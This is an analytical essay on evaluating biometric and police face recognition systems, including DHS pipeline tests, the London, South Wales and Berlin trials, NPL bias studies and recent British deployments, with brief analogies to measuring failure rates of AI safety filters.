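The phone tests show how hard it is to predict a whole system from its parts. SAIC's *A 'Real' Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) cites a DHS evaluation of 3,024 combinations of card checks, face matchers and liveness checks. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. The 2023–24 tests included 12 card checks, 12 matchers that could compare a face with a card, and 21 liveness systems, which make exactly 3,024 possible combinations. This suggests that DHS calculated the combined results from the separate tests.

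Such a calculation has to assume how often the same people fail at more than one step, because separate tests of each step cannot show this. Suppose each of three steps passes 77% of genuine users. If the failures are independent, 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77, or 46%, get through all three. If the same people fail every time, 77% get through, and if nobody fails more than one step, only 31% do.

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), a study for the US General Services Administration, took the other approach and tested five complete products already on sale. Volunteers followed the steps on their own, outside a laboratory. SAIC gives the median acceptance rate as 85%, meaning the median product turned away about one genuine user in seven, and reports significant differences between demographic groups. The 85% is not directly comparable with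 the DHS median of 46%, which covers every possible mixture of parts, including many that no sensible buyer would choose.

An AI product can also have several steps. Suppose a company's assistant looks up a relevant document, a model writes an answer from it, a filter blocks unsafe text and an employee approves the result. The search misses the right document for 10% of questions. The model answers 2% of questions wrongly even with the right document, the filter blocks 3% of good answers, and the employee rejects 1% of the good answers that remain. If any one of these failures leaves the customer without a good answer, then:

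total failure = 1 − (0.90 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99) = 15.3%

Halving the model's error rate reduces the total to 14.4%, while halving the search failures reduces it to 10.6%. The model would score 98% on a benchmark that gave it the right document.

This calculation is less reliable for an AI product than for a checkpoint. When a camera gets no picture, the process stops and the failure is visible. A model that receives the wrong document may still write a fluent answer, and the 2% error rate does not apply to that answer. The employee may correct the mistake, or miss it because the answer reads well.

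Overlapping failures are also more dangerous when the later steps are safeguards. Suppose the model writes a harmful answer to 2% of a certain kind of request, the filter misses 5% of those answers and the employee misses 10% of those the filter lets through. Then one such request in 10,000 leads to harm. If the employee trusts the filter and approves everything that passes it, the rate rises to one in 1,000. Separate tests of the filter and the employee would not reveal this increase, but a staged test of the whole product could if the employee worked as usual.

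### What volunteers do not show

Rally volunteers know that they are in a test. In 2022 DHS assigned some of them to play travellers who did not want to be photographed. Real travellers may be late, annoyed or determined to avoid the camera. But frequent travellers also get used to the equipment, which is new to the volunteers, so results in the field could be better or worse than in the test.

The sessions are also short. The 2022 rally lasted 11 days, too little time to observe a change of season, the effects of a software update or habits people develop over months.

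Staff behaviour is also largely missing from the rallies, because they were designed to test equipment that runs unattended. Vemury lists human decisions among the parts of a face recognition system, and an FBI example from the National Academies shows why they need to be studied in real use. After the bureau introduced its national fingerprint system in 1999, it tracked the system's performance for five years and found that examiners always confirmed matches the computer scored above a certain level. The FBI then let the system accept those matches automatically, which removed human review from about 25% of the matches that had previously needed it. This evidence came from examiners doing their ordinary work on unscreened cases.

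A staged test can also leave out part of the pipeline because nobody thought to include it. The US Army rushed portable biometric kits to Iraq and Afghanistan without the usual acceptance tests, then discovered that the FBI could not use the fingerprints the kits collected. The original design did not include a way to send prints to the FBI's system, so a test with volunteers would have exposed the fault only if the testers had tried to send prints there.

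The Identity and Data Sciences Laboratory told the legislators that its scenario tests predict errors in the field, especially user errors and differences between demographic groups. It gave no field error rates to support this, and it has an interest in the answer because it runs such tests. It also recommended checking systems after they enter service. It advised buyers to choose candidates from NIST's results, test them with realistic pictures, and confirm that the version on sale is the one the testers examined.

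Walt Disney World went further when it looked for a replacement for the finger readers at its turnstiles. In laboratory tests, Disney gave each device ideal conditions and dropped any that could not beat the existing readers. In its "technology" tests, staff pushed conditions such as lighting or background noise to extremes to find where a device failed. Its "scenario" tests used real guests at the live site, so under the ISO/IEC standard they would be closer to operational tests. Staff often filmed the guests, and the National Academies note that such video can reveal people enrolling with one finger and later presenting another. An error log would show only a failed match. Disney updated its estimate of costs and benefits after each round and kept measuring errors and queue speeds once a system was in service.

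## Live use: police face recognition trials in Europe, 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, European police forces tried face recognition on real crowds. A mistake has no consequences for volunteers at a mock checkpoint, but in the British trials a match could lead to an arrest. In live face recognition, a camera films people as they walk past, and software compares each face with a watchlist, the set of faces the police are looking for. If the similarity is above a set threshold, the software sends an alert. An officer in a van or control room then compares the two pictures and, if they look alike, asks colleagues in the street to stop the person and check their identity.

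Yeung and Li (2025) compared four of these trials in *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'*. The Metropolitan Police in London (the Met) and South Wales Police searched for wanted people. The German Federal Police, at a Berlin railway station, and the city of Nice, at its carnival, searched for volunteers. The table combines Yeung and Li's figures with those of the trials' evaluators. South Wales Police had carried out 69 deployments by 2020, but the table covers only those in the period that Cardiff University studied.

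| | London | South Wales | Berlin | Nice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | August 2016 to February 2019 | June 2017 to March 2018 | August 2017 to July 2018 | Three days in February 2019 |
| Site | Streets, a carnival, a parade and a ferry port | Sports matches, concerts and other events | Südkreuz station | One carnival entrance |
| Watchlist | 42 to 2,401 people | Usually 600 to 800; 1,200 at the largest event | 312 volunteers, later 201 | 8 volunteers |
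| People scanned | About 18,260 faces | No count at the largest event | About 26,000 a day | Volunteers and consenting visitors |
| Alerts | 150 | 2,856 | 11,157 false alerts in the weeks checked | Staged |
| Correct alerts | 10, after identity checks | 132, in the operators' judgement | 77% of volunteers' passes, later over 80% | Staged |
| Arrests | 9 | 18 | None | None |
| Evaluator | Essex University (last six deployments); National Physical Laboratory (all ten) | Cardiff University | German Federal Police | The city |

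### The Champions League final in Cardiff

South Wales Police first used live face recognition in June 2017, when Cardiff hosted the Champions League football final. According to the BBC's *2,000 wrongly matched with possible criminals at Champions League*, 2,297 of the software's 2,470 alerts (93%) were wrong. Fortune (2018) gives the same total, with 173 correct alerts. The chief constable said that officers had not acted on the wrong alerts and had arrested nobody by mistake.

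*An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018), from Cardiff University, reported different numbers: 2,632 alerts, of which operators confirmed 78, and one arrest. Missing records may explain part of the difference, because the operators' logbooks gave no clear decision for 654 alerts at the force's first three events. On either count, fewer than one alert in ten was correct.

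The share of the crowd that the software wrongly flagged was much smaller. The BBC reports that about 170,000 people were in Cardiff for the match. If the cameras scanned each of them once, the software wrongly flagged about 1.4%. Lloyd, in *The operational and ethical challenges in the police use*, puts the extra footfall over the whole week at more than 1.5 million, which would lower the rate to about 0.15%. The real rate is unknown because the force did not start counting the faces it scanned until that autumn.

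Most of the alerts could be wrong while few people were wrongly flagged because hardly anyone in the crowd was on the watchlist. The base rate is how common the thing sought is in the population being tested. If b is the base rate, h is the share of watchlisted passers-by that the software flags, and f is the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake, then:

share of alerts that are correct = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

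If 250 of the 170,000 people were on the watchlist, a base rate of about 0.15%, the 173 correct alerts would mean that the software found 69% of them. The 2,297 wrong alerts would mean that it also flagged 1.35% of the other 169,750 people. Only 7% of all alerts were correct. If the same software, with the same threshold, were used at the door of a room where 500 of 1,000 people were on the watchlist, it would flag 346 of them correctly and about seven of the others by mistake, so 98% of its alerts would be correct. Nobody could predict the share of correct alerts at either site from NIST's error rates without knowing the base rate there.

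The same arithmetic applies to a filter that looks for dangerous requests to an AI model. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a filter that catches 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones per million requests. A reviewer who sees that 99% of flags are wrong may conclude that the filter is useless, even though it catches 90% of dangerous requests.

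South Wales Police could reduce wrong alerts by raising the threshold. NEC, whose software both British forces used, had recommended a similarity score of 0.55, which produced so many wrong alerts at the final that operators became bored and frustrated. The force tried 0.60 at an Elvis festival, got very few alerts, and then used 0.57 and later 0.59. By the Six Nations rugby matches, operators confirmed 46% of alerts, up from 3% at the final. Davies and colleagues attribute the improvement to a new algorithm and the operators' growing familiarity with the settings. The force had also stopped putting photographs from social media on its watchlists. It had no count of the wanted people missed at each threshold, so it could judge the thresholds only by the alerts they produced.

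### Why London has several error rates

For *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019), researchers from Essex University watched the last six of the Met's ten deployments, in Stratford, Soho and Romford, and recorded what happened after each alert. The software produced 46 alerts. The researchers excluded three that came before the street teams were ready and one that repeated an earlier match, leaving 42. Officers rejected 16 of these as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people. They failed to reach four, usually because they lost them in the crowd, and checked the identity of the other 22. The software had matched eight of them correctly and 14 wrongly.

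These counts support at least three error rates, and the Met's figures for all ten deployments suggest a fourth:

| What counts as an error | Divided by | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 alerts that officers rejected | 42 alerts | 38% |
| 14 stops of the wrong person | 22 stops | 64% |
| 34 alerts that no identity check confirmed | 42 alerts | 81% |
| 17 stops of the wrong person, in all ten deployments | About 18,260 faces | 0.09% |

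The 38% comes from the South Wales method, which treats the operator's judgement as correct. That judgement was unreliable in London, where officers were wrong about 14 of the 22 people they stopped. The South Wales figure of 46% correct alerts is unreliable for the same reason.

The 81% figure made headlines, such as *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019). The figure counts all 20 unchecked alerts as wrong, although some may have been right. The share of wrong alerts therefore lies between 33% and 81%. The higher end is more likely because officers had already rejected 16 of the 20, some of them probably for obvious differences in age or sex. Fussey and Murray allowed for this uncertainty by writing that only eight matches were "verifiably correct".

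The Met preferred to divide false alerts by the number of faces scanned. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the force's senior technologist put the rate at one per 1,000 faces. This is compatible with the Essex result. If about one passer-by in 3,000 is on the watchlist, and the software finds 70% of watchlisted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, 81% of its alerts will be wrong.

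The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, evaluated all ten deployments for the Met and reached a more favourable conclusion than the Essex team, but their basic counts are consistent. Yeung and Li report that over the ten deployments, officers stopped people after 27 alerts, ten of which were correct, and made nine arrests. Fussey and Murray counted 22 stops and eight correct matches in the last six deployments, which leaves five stops and two correct matches for the first four. One of those two may be the repeated match that the Essex researchers left out.

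The 0.1% is harder to reproduce. If only stops of the wrong person count as errors, there were 17 among 18,260 faces, or 0.09%. But the ten deployments produced 150 alerts, and officers confirmed only ten. If the other 140 count as errors, the rate is 0.77%, about eight times as high. Most of the 140 came from one weekend at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2017, when the Met still used an older algorithm and got 96 alerts. The Met may have calculated its figure differently, but anyone who quotes a rate per face should say whether it counts all wrong alerts or only mistaken stops.

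Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against face recognition, cites a day at Oxford Circus in 2020 when the Met scanned 8,600 faces and got eight alerts, seven of them wrong. The error rate was 88% per alert and 0.08% per face. The rate per alert measures how far an officer can trust an alert, while the rate per face measures how likely an innocent passer-by is to trigger one. The Met later reported ten false alerts in a year, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

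The two evaluations also differ on the effect of watchlist size. The National Physical Laboratory attributed most of the arrests to larger watchlists; eight arrests came in the last few deployments. Fussey and Murray found no direct relationship between watchlist size and the number of alerts. The software produced five alerts in Stratford with 489 people on the list, and five on the first day in Soho with 2,226. Neither result isolates the effect of watchlist size, because the evaluations used different measures (arrests and alerts) and the deployments also differed in crowd density, cameras and hours.

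### Counting the people the system missed

The Met could check the identities of people who triggered alerts, but not of the thousands who triggered none, so its records did not show which wanted people the software had missed. Yeung and Li therefore argue that the London and South Wales trials could not measure the software's accuracy, only the correct and incorrect alerts that officers recorded.

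Testers can solve this problem by sending people they can identify past the camera. Both British forces kept a second, "blue" watchlist of police officers and staff who took part in the tests. If the testers record every time one of these participants passes the camera, the miss rate is the share of passes without a correct alert.

In January 2020 the Met claimed that its cameras identified 70% of suspects, a figure DIGIT also reports. It must come from the same kind of count, because nobody knew how many real suspects had passed the cameras. In Cardiff, the researchers ran a small field trial with people they had enrolled themselves. The software recognised about 76% of them, which the researchers called a "very rudimentary indication of accuracy". Clothing that covered part of the face made recognition harder.

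By the rule of 30, a test like this needs only about 100 independent passes to measure a miss rate of around 30%. It also needs good records. In South Wales, the recording of blue alerts became unreliable, and Davies and colleagues had to leave them out of their analysis of later events. Police staff may also be easier to recognise than suspects, since they have no reason to hide from the camera.

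Known volunteers also help testers measure differences between demographic groups, because the volunteers can state their own ethnicity. The British forces had to guess the ethnicity of the people who triggered alerts, so their figures on racial bias were unreliable.

An AI developer has the same difficulty with harmful requests that its filters miss. It can review the flagged requests to see how many were flagged wrongly, but to measure the misses it would have to plant its own harmful requests in production traffic or check a sample of unflagged requests.

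### Volunteers at Berlin Südkreuz

The Berlin trial used planted people on a much larger scale. The German Federal Police enrolled 312 volunteers who regularly used Südkreuz station and gave them transponders so the testers knew when a volunteer was near the cameras. Each volunteer received a €25 voucher, and a few of those who passed the cameras most often won Apple watches. Three face recognition products ran on the station's existing cameras for a year.

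This was a scenario test under the biometric definitions, although it took place on a real site. The testers had recruited the people they were looking for, knew who they were and took no police action. But some of the false alerts came from ordinary passengers, who were present in their usual numbers. The database contained only volunteers, so any alert on another passenger was wrong, and the testers had ground truth for both false alerts and missed matches.

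The results come from *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (Bundesregierung, 2018), the German federal government's answers to questions from members of parliament. The database held good photographs in the first half of the trial and several pictures of each volunteer from the station's own cameras in the second. The testers also combined the three products. An "or" combination counts an alert from any product, while an "and" combination requires the products to agree. The last column applies each rate to the 26,000 people the cameras recorded on an average day.

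| Test | Volunteers found | False alerts | False alerts per day at this station |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half, products combined | 76.7% | 0.67% | About 174 |
| Second half, "or" combination | Over 80% | 0.34% | About 88 |
| Second half, "and" combination | About two thirds | 0.00018% | About one every three weeks |

The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, called the results unconvincing and accused the police of deliberately manipulating the figures to make them look less disastrous. Members of parliament from the Left Party quoted this criticism and objected that the headline result of 76.7% came from three products together, while a single product found only 68.5% of volunteers on average. They also objected that in the second half of the trial, the software only had to recognise people in pictures from the same cameras that had supplied the database.

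Both objections are reasonable. A police force could buy three products and combine them, but it would get more false alerts, and it should not expect one product alone to do as well. Pictures from the same cameras probably match the live footage in angle and lighting, which could explain why the hit rate rose when the photographs got worse. Having several pictures of each person may also have helped. The government said that the second half of the trial was meant to imitate poor-quality photographs of wanted people, and that police already used images from station cameras in public appeals.

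The Federal Police judged two of the three products suitable for practical use and expected the technology to add considerable value to police work. In November 2018 the German government had not yet reached a final view, but it stressed that the software would only raise an alert and an officer would decide what to do. It also saw no reason why results in real use should differ from those in the trial.

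That last claim is too strong. Some volunteers won prizes for walking past the cameras as often as possible, while a fugitive has reason to avoid them or look away. The government also assumed officers would spot false alerts by comparing the pictures, but acknowledged that the trial had not tested this. The 14 mistaken stops in London suggest that officers would miss many false alerts. In January 2020 the interior ministry decided not to install face recognition for the time being and to add more ordinary cameras instead.

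Nice ran a much smaller test, with six cameras at one entrance to its carnival and software that a supplier provided free. Volunteers acted out scenes such as the search for a lost child. Only eight people supplied photographs, including one who wore a disguise and one whose picture was 40 years old. The city declared the trial a success. Even if the software had recognised all eight on their only pass, its true miss rate could have been as high as 31%, by the calculation behind the rule of 3. The crowd also moved through security gates in a controlled way, so the result would not apply to an open street.

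### From a correct match to a useful arrest

Yeung and Li distinguish functional performance from operational effectiveness. Functional performance is how well the technology does its specific task, here matching faces. Operational effectiveness is whether using it achieves the organisation's purpose, such as finding and arresting wanted people. The trials in Berlin and Nice tested functional performance in real settings. Those in London and South Wales tried to test operational effectiveness, which is harder because it depends on officers, radios, records and procedures as well as software.

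In South Wales, many of these other parts failed. Street teams were often busy elsewhere when an alert came. At a boxing match, one operator wanted a woman's identity checked, but no team was available. The cameras zoomed in so closely on faces that operators had trouble telling colleagues where a person was standing, which would be even harder at a rugby match where many people wear the same red shirt. A phone app meant to send alerts to the street teams kept losing its connection. The software slowed down or froze when the picture was full of people, and the cameras worked badly in poor light. A technology test would have missed all of these problems, except possibly the effect of poor light.

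A correct match could also lead to the wrong outcome. The Met had to assemble its watchlists by hand from several databases, and some entries were out of date. Officers stopped people over serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, then arrested them for lesser ones. Fussey and Murray doubted that the lesser offences would have justified putting these people on the watchlist. Such a stop looks like a success in the trial statistics because it counts as a correct alert and perhaps an arrest.

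Yeung and Li argue that testers should therefore state in advance the purpose of the test, the evidence they will collect and the result that would count as success. The Met set technical goals for each deployment, but Fussey and Murray found no clear plan for testing whether the technology was useful to the police. South Wales Police wanted to test "overall utility" and hoped to learn about crime prevention, but its evaluators could not measure any effect on crime. The number of arrests is not enough to show whether the technology was useful. Judging whether nine arrests in ten deployments is a good result requires knowing how many officers took part and whom they would have caught without the cameras.

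### Consent and the law

A test on real crowds can harm people who never agreed to take part. The British forces could not ask everyone in the street for consent, so they relied on their general common law powers to prevent crime and keep the peace. At the first London deployments, people had no way to avoid the cameras until the data protection regulator and campaign groups insisted on one. The Met put detailed information online only in July 2018, after five deployments. In a 2019 survey of 1,092 Londoners, 57% considered police use of the technology acceptable, but only 45% of those aged 16 to 24 did.

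The Met's deployments were both experiments and police operations, so someone who turned away from the camera was declining to take part in research but could look suspicious to an officer. Briefings in Stratford told officers that avoiding the cameras was not suspicious in itself, yet some still treated it as a reason to intervene. Avoidance also weakens the test, because people who avoid the cameras are missing from the data on how well the system works.

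Using volunteers reduces these problems but does not remove them. In Berlin, the police marked the test areas with signs so that other passengers could avoid them, but critics doubted that everyone knew what the signs meant. The volunteers learned only later that their transponders had recorded their speed and the temperature.

Ed Bridges, a privacy campaigner, challenged the South Wales trials in court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled them unlawful because they breached data protection, equality and human rights law. ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) reports that the court saw no clear evidence of racial or sexual bias in the software, but found that the force had not done all it could to check. Police who buy such a product therefore have to check it for bias themselves. The court did not decide whether police use of live face recognition is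 lawful in general, and lawyers still disagreed about what the judgment meant years later. In 2022 the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy at Cambridge University concluded that the London and South Wales trials did not meet minimum ethical and legal standards. A court challenge to the Met's use of the technology failed in April 2026, according to The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026).

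Article 60 of the EU's AI Act now covers tests of this kind. Anyone who wants to test certain high-risk AI systems in real conditions must first get a market surveillance authority to approve a testing plan. The European Commission must specify the plan's detailed contents, but had not done so when Yeung and Li wrote in 2025. Yeung and Li want the Commission to require that tests produce reliable evidence, protect the people affected and comply with the law. These requirements would be hardest to meet in an operational trial like London's, because getting informed consent is impractical in an open street and a wrong alert can lead to a police stop.

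## Police face recognition in routine use, 2023 to 2026

The early British trials could not show how many wanted people the software missed. In late 2021 the Met and South Wales Police hired the National Physical Laboratory to find out and check whether the software worked equally well for different groups. Several British forces now use live face recognition regularly, so their records can be compared with what the laboratory measured.

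### The 2023 test of the live system

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes a test that combined elements of technology, scenario and operational testing. In July and August 2022, 405 recruited people walked past police cameras during five real deployments, four in London's West End and one in Cardiff. Most came from agencies that supply film extras, and the youngest were police cadets. Staff scanned a barcode on each person's badge after every walk, so the testers knew who had passed and when.

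The testers kept these volunteers off the live watchlist to avoid disturbing the police operation. They saved the video and later replayed it through the same NEC software, using a watchlist of the volunteers' photographs and about 178,000 custody pictures. The test therefore combined the cameras, light and crowds of an operational test with the volunteers of a scenario test. As in a technology test, the testers could repeat the replay at any threshold.

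The watchlist was about 20 times larger than any the police had used. With only about 4,000 walks, a normal watchlist would have produced almost no false alerts. Mansfield then scaled the results down, assuming that false alerts are proportional to watchlist size, which is roughly true while they are rare. At a threshold of 0.60, 12 of the 4,000 walks caused a false alert, or 0.30%. Dividing by 17.8 to scale this to a watchlist of 10,000 gives 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000.

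| Threshold | Volunteers found | False alerts, 178,000 pictures | Expected with 10,000 pictures | Expected with 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 0.007% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 0.003% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 0.002% |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% | 0.002% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | Below 0.004% | Below 0.001% |
| 0.64 | 79% | None | Below 0.004% | Below 0.001% |

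The headline result is in the fourth row, where the software found 89% of volunteers and raised one false alert per 6,000 people. This was a large improvement on the earlier London trials, where the software found about 72% and wrongly flagged about 1 in 1,000. But there were only 12 false alerts, well below the 30 errors that the rule of 30 requires. If the alerts were independent, the true rate could lie between about 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 11,000, and the uncertainty is greater than that because only seven people caused all 12.

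The software also missed far more people in the street video than in still photographs. When the testers searched the same large database with still photographs of the volunteers, the right person came first every time. The right person scored below 0.653 in only 13 of about 4,000 searches, so a threshold at that level would have missed about 0.3% of them. On the street video, the software missed 21%, even at the slightly laxer threshold of 0.64. The algorithm and the people were the same, so most of the difference must come from filming people as they walk through a crowd. Some of it may come from compression of the saved video, which would not affect a live system.

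Crowding clearly affected the hit rate. On the busiest day the software found 91% of volunteers taller than 170 cm but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them. Most of the cadets came that day, which helps explain why the hit rate was lowest for people under 21. Black women had the lowest hit rate of any combination of ethnicity and sex, at 83%, but the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant.

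False alerts were less evenly spread. At a threshold of 0.56 they affected 33 volunteers, of whom 22 were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the walks. At 0.60 they affected four Asian and three Black volunteers. Mansfield found no significant imbalance at that setting, but if every group had faced the same risk, there would have been only a 1.5% chance that none of the seven was white. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the pattern was picked out after the results were known. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or higher, where false alerts are so rare that a difference between groups affects few people.

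The volunteers were easier for the software to recognize than a wanted person would be. The testers had photographed them within a day or two of the walks, so their faces had not aged, and had told them not to look down at their phones. In Cardiff, the heat broke the cameras, and the software found far fewer volunteers after a hurried replacement. The testers then adjusted the software to accept smaller and more angled faces and replayed the video, which restored the hit rate. Cardiff's final figure of 94%, the best of the five days, therefore includes a correction that the officers on the street did not have.

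### The software that searches custody photographs

British police also search for faces after a crime. A detective submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns a list of similar faces from the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software, made by Cognitec, on the still photographs from 2022. In 3,513 searches for people who were in the database, the software ranked the right person first 3,510 times.

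That score leaves out searches for people who are not in the database. Unless the police set a threshold, such a search still returns a list of candidates, all of them wrong. The laboratory therefore ran another 3,914 searches for such people and counted how often the software returned any candidate scoring above each threshold.

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong candidate returned, all searches | White people | Asian people | Black men | Black women |
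|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

The laboratory did not say which threshold the police use, and the threshold matters more than anything else in the table. The same test gives an error rate for Black women of zero at one threshold and 72% at another. Detectives also have a reason to prefer a low threshold, because they can dismiss a wrong candidate in a few minutes but may lose the case if they miss a suspect. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 would lose about eight of every 100 correct matches.

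A wrong match in a database search puts at risk somebody whose custody picture resembles the suspect, rather than a passer-by as in live use. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly placed first in searches for people not in the database, if the searches followed the ethnic and gender mix of police arrests. Without a threshold, Black women would make up 4% of those wrongly placed first. At a threshold of 0.70 their share would rise to 9%, but only 13% of the searches would return anyone, so their number per 1,000 searches would fall from about 40 to about 12. These estimates assume a database with equal numbers from each group, which a real police database would not have.

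The laboratory has reused the 2022 material to test other products. It tested an Idemia algorithm intended for a new Home Office matching service (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) and a live system from Corsight (National Physical Laboratory, 2026). Reusing the material makes the products easier to compare, but every result depends on the same group of about 400 people, photographed over a few summer days. The pictures were taken for a scenario test but now serve as a recorded database, with the limits that Wayman and colleagues described.

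### One false alert in half a million faces

On 11 February 2026 British Transport Police (BTP), which covers the railways, began a face recognition trial at London stations. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that BTP scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests directly from the technology. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) quotes BTP as saying in August that no alert had led to a confirmed match. Officers made 13 arrests during the deployments, but BTP did not credit any of them to face recognition.

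British Transport Police's (BTP) trial of live facial recognition at London railway stations cost £320,786 for 18 deployments, or nearly £18,000 each, according to Российская газета's *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), a Russian newspaper report based on the Guardian's. BTP had already decided to continue the trial, and announced its extension to November in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

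At the laboratory's headline rate of 1 in 6,000, scanning 500,000 people should have produced about 83 false alerts. But that rate applies to a threshold of 0.60 and a watchlist of 10,000. British Transport Police's *Live Facial Recognition (LFR) Pilot*, a list of questions and answers, gives the threshold as 0.64. The laboratory's other results give these predictions for 500,000 faces:

| Threshold | Watchlist of 10,000 | Watchlist of 1,000 |
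|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | About 83 false alerts | About 8 |
| 0.64 | Fewer than 20 | Fewer than 5 |

The higher threshold could explain the whole gap, because the comparison with 83 uses the error rate at a setting that BTP never used. The laboratory saw no false alerts at 0.64, so its figures for that threshold are only upper limits, and a single false alert is consistent with both.

A small watchlist may have contributed. BTP did not give its size in the questions and answers, but said it contained only people of interest to the force, from its own custody pictures. Size alone is a less likely explanation. At a threshold of 0.60, a list of 1,000 people would have less than a 1% chance of producing at most one false alert, and the expected number would be one only for a list of about 120.

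Manchester's figures also suggest that false alerts can be rare even when the watchlist is not small. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) covers five days in the city centre in December 2025 and January 2026, when police scanned 114,484 faces against watchlists of about 9,000. The laboratory's headline rate would predict about 18 false alerts, but the police recorded none. However, they counted three unconfirmed alerts as true, any of which could have been false.

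Newer software is a weak explanation, because British Transport Police names its algorithm as NEC's NeoFace M40 and cites the laboratory's 2023 report as a test of that algorithm. The difference in counting methods may matter more. The laboratory counted each walk past the camera by a person it could identify, while a police system counts the faces it detects. If the station system counted some commuters more than once as they crossed the concourse, 500,000 faces would represent fewer than 500,000 people.

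The absence of correct alerts is harder to interpret than the single false one. At a threshold of 0.64, the laboratory found 79% of its volunteers. If the station cameras performed as well, the chance of missing both of two watchlisted people would be about 4%, so hardly anyone on the list can have walked past with their face visible. But if the cameras performed much worse, as the replacement camera in Cardiff did at first, many wanted people may have passed unnoticed. A system that misses nearly everyone also produces few false alerts. Planting volunteers, as in the Berlin trial, would have shown which explanation was right.

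If an AI developer reported one harmful answer in 500,000 conversations, the same uncertainty would remain. The safeguards might have worked well, or very few users might have asked for anything dangerous.

The watchlist may have been too narrow to be useful. British Transport Police restricted it to their own suspects in serious cases, but four of the people officers arrested during the deployments were wanted by other forces. A wider list might have flagged them if they passed the cameras. Fraser Sampson, an expert on biometrics and surveillance cameras quoted by Rossiyskaya Gazeta, said that the site, time of day, watchlist and likelihood of particular people being present must all match.

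Other official limits on false alerts are far above current rates. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* advises forces to keep the rate at or below 1 in 1,000 in most scenarios. BTP could have wrongly flagged 500 people without exceeding that limit.

### The case for benefit and the critics' reply

The Metropolitan Police's trial in Croydon, south London, had almost the same false-alert record as the station trial but a very different outcome. The force fixed cameras to lampposts between October 2025 and March 2026. Its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition* reports that more than 470,000 people walked past and that the system gave one false alert. According to the IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial*, the operation led to 170 arrests, including those of a man wanted for rape and a woman wanted for more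 than 20 years for missing a court date.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests after alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTP, London stations | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Met, Croydon | Over 470,000 | 1 | 170 |
| Greater Manchester, five city-centre days | 114,484 | 0 | 14 |

The difference between the first two rows depends on who was on the watchlist, who walked past and what officers did next, so no measure of false alerts could have predicted it. Yeung and Li distinguished functional performance from operational effectiveness, and the useful deployment here differed from the useless one in operational effectiveness.

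The Met also credits the cameras with a 10.5% fall in crime in Croydon compared with the same period a year earlier. The evidence for that claim is weaker than for the arrest count, because crime could have fallen for other reasons, including the presence of the officers who waited nearby to make the stops. BTP, for example, also reported less crime during the deployments in its station trial, although its cameras had found no wanted people. It attributed the fall to wider policing and the presence of more officers.

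*England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, objects that nobody outside the Met can check the Croydon results, because the force has not released the full evaluation. The objection is especially sound for the false alerts, because the Met counted them itself and the count depends on how officers classified alerts they never followed up.

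The Met scanned more than three million faces across London in a year and had ten false alerts, a rate of about 0.0003%. Eight of the ten involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The BBC quotes the Met as saying that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But if half of the people scanned were black and everyone faced the same risk, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance about 5% of the time. If 40% were black, the chance would be about 1%. The Met's conclusion therefore holds only if the crowd was at least half black or the test allowed for something else, such as the make-up of the watchlist. Black people would face more false alerts if the watchlist contained more people who looked like them, even if the algorithm treated everyone alike.

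Police in Western Australia have made a similar case with NEC's software. *Western Australia Police claim LFR trial success after 900K scans* (McConvey, 2026) reports 900,000 scans in three months and quotes the force's claim of a "tangible increase in community safety". The number of scans shows how much the police used the system. To support the claim, the force would need at least the numbers of correct and false alerts, the arrests that followed, and an estimate of what would have happened without the cameras.

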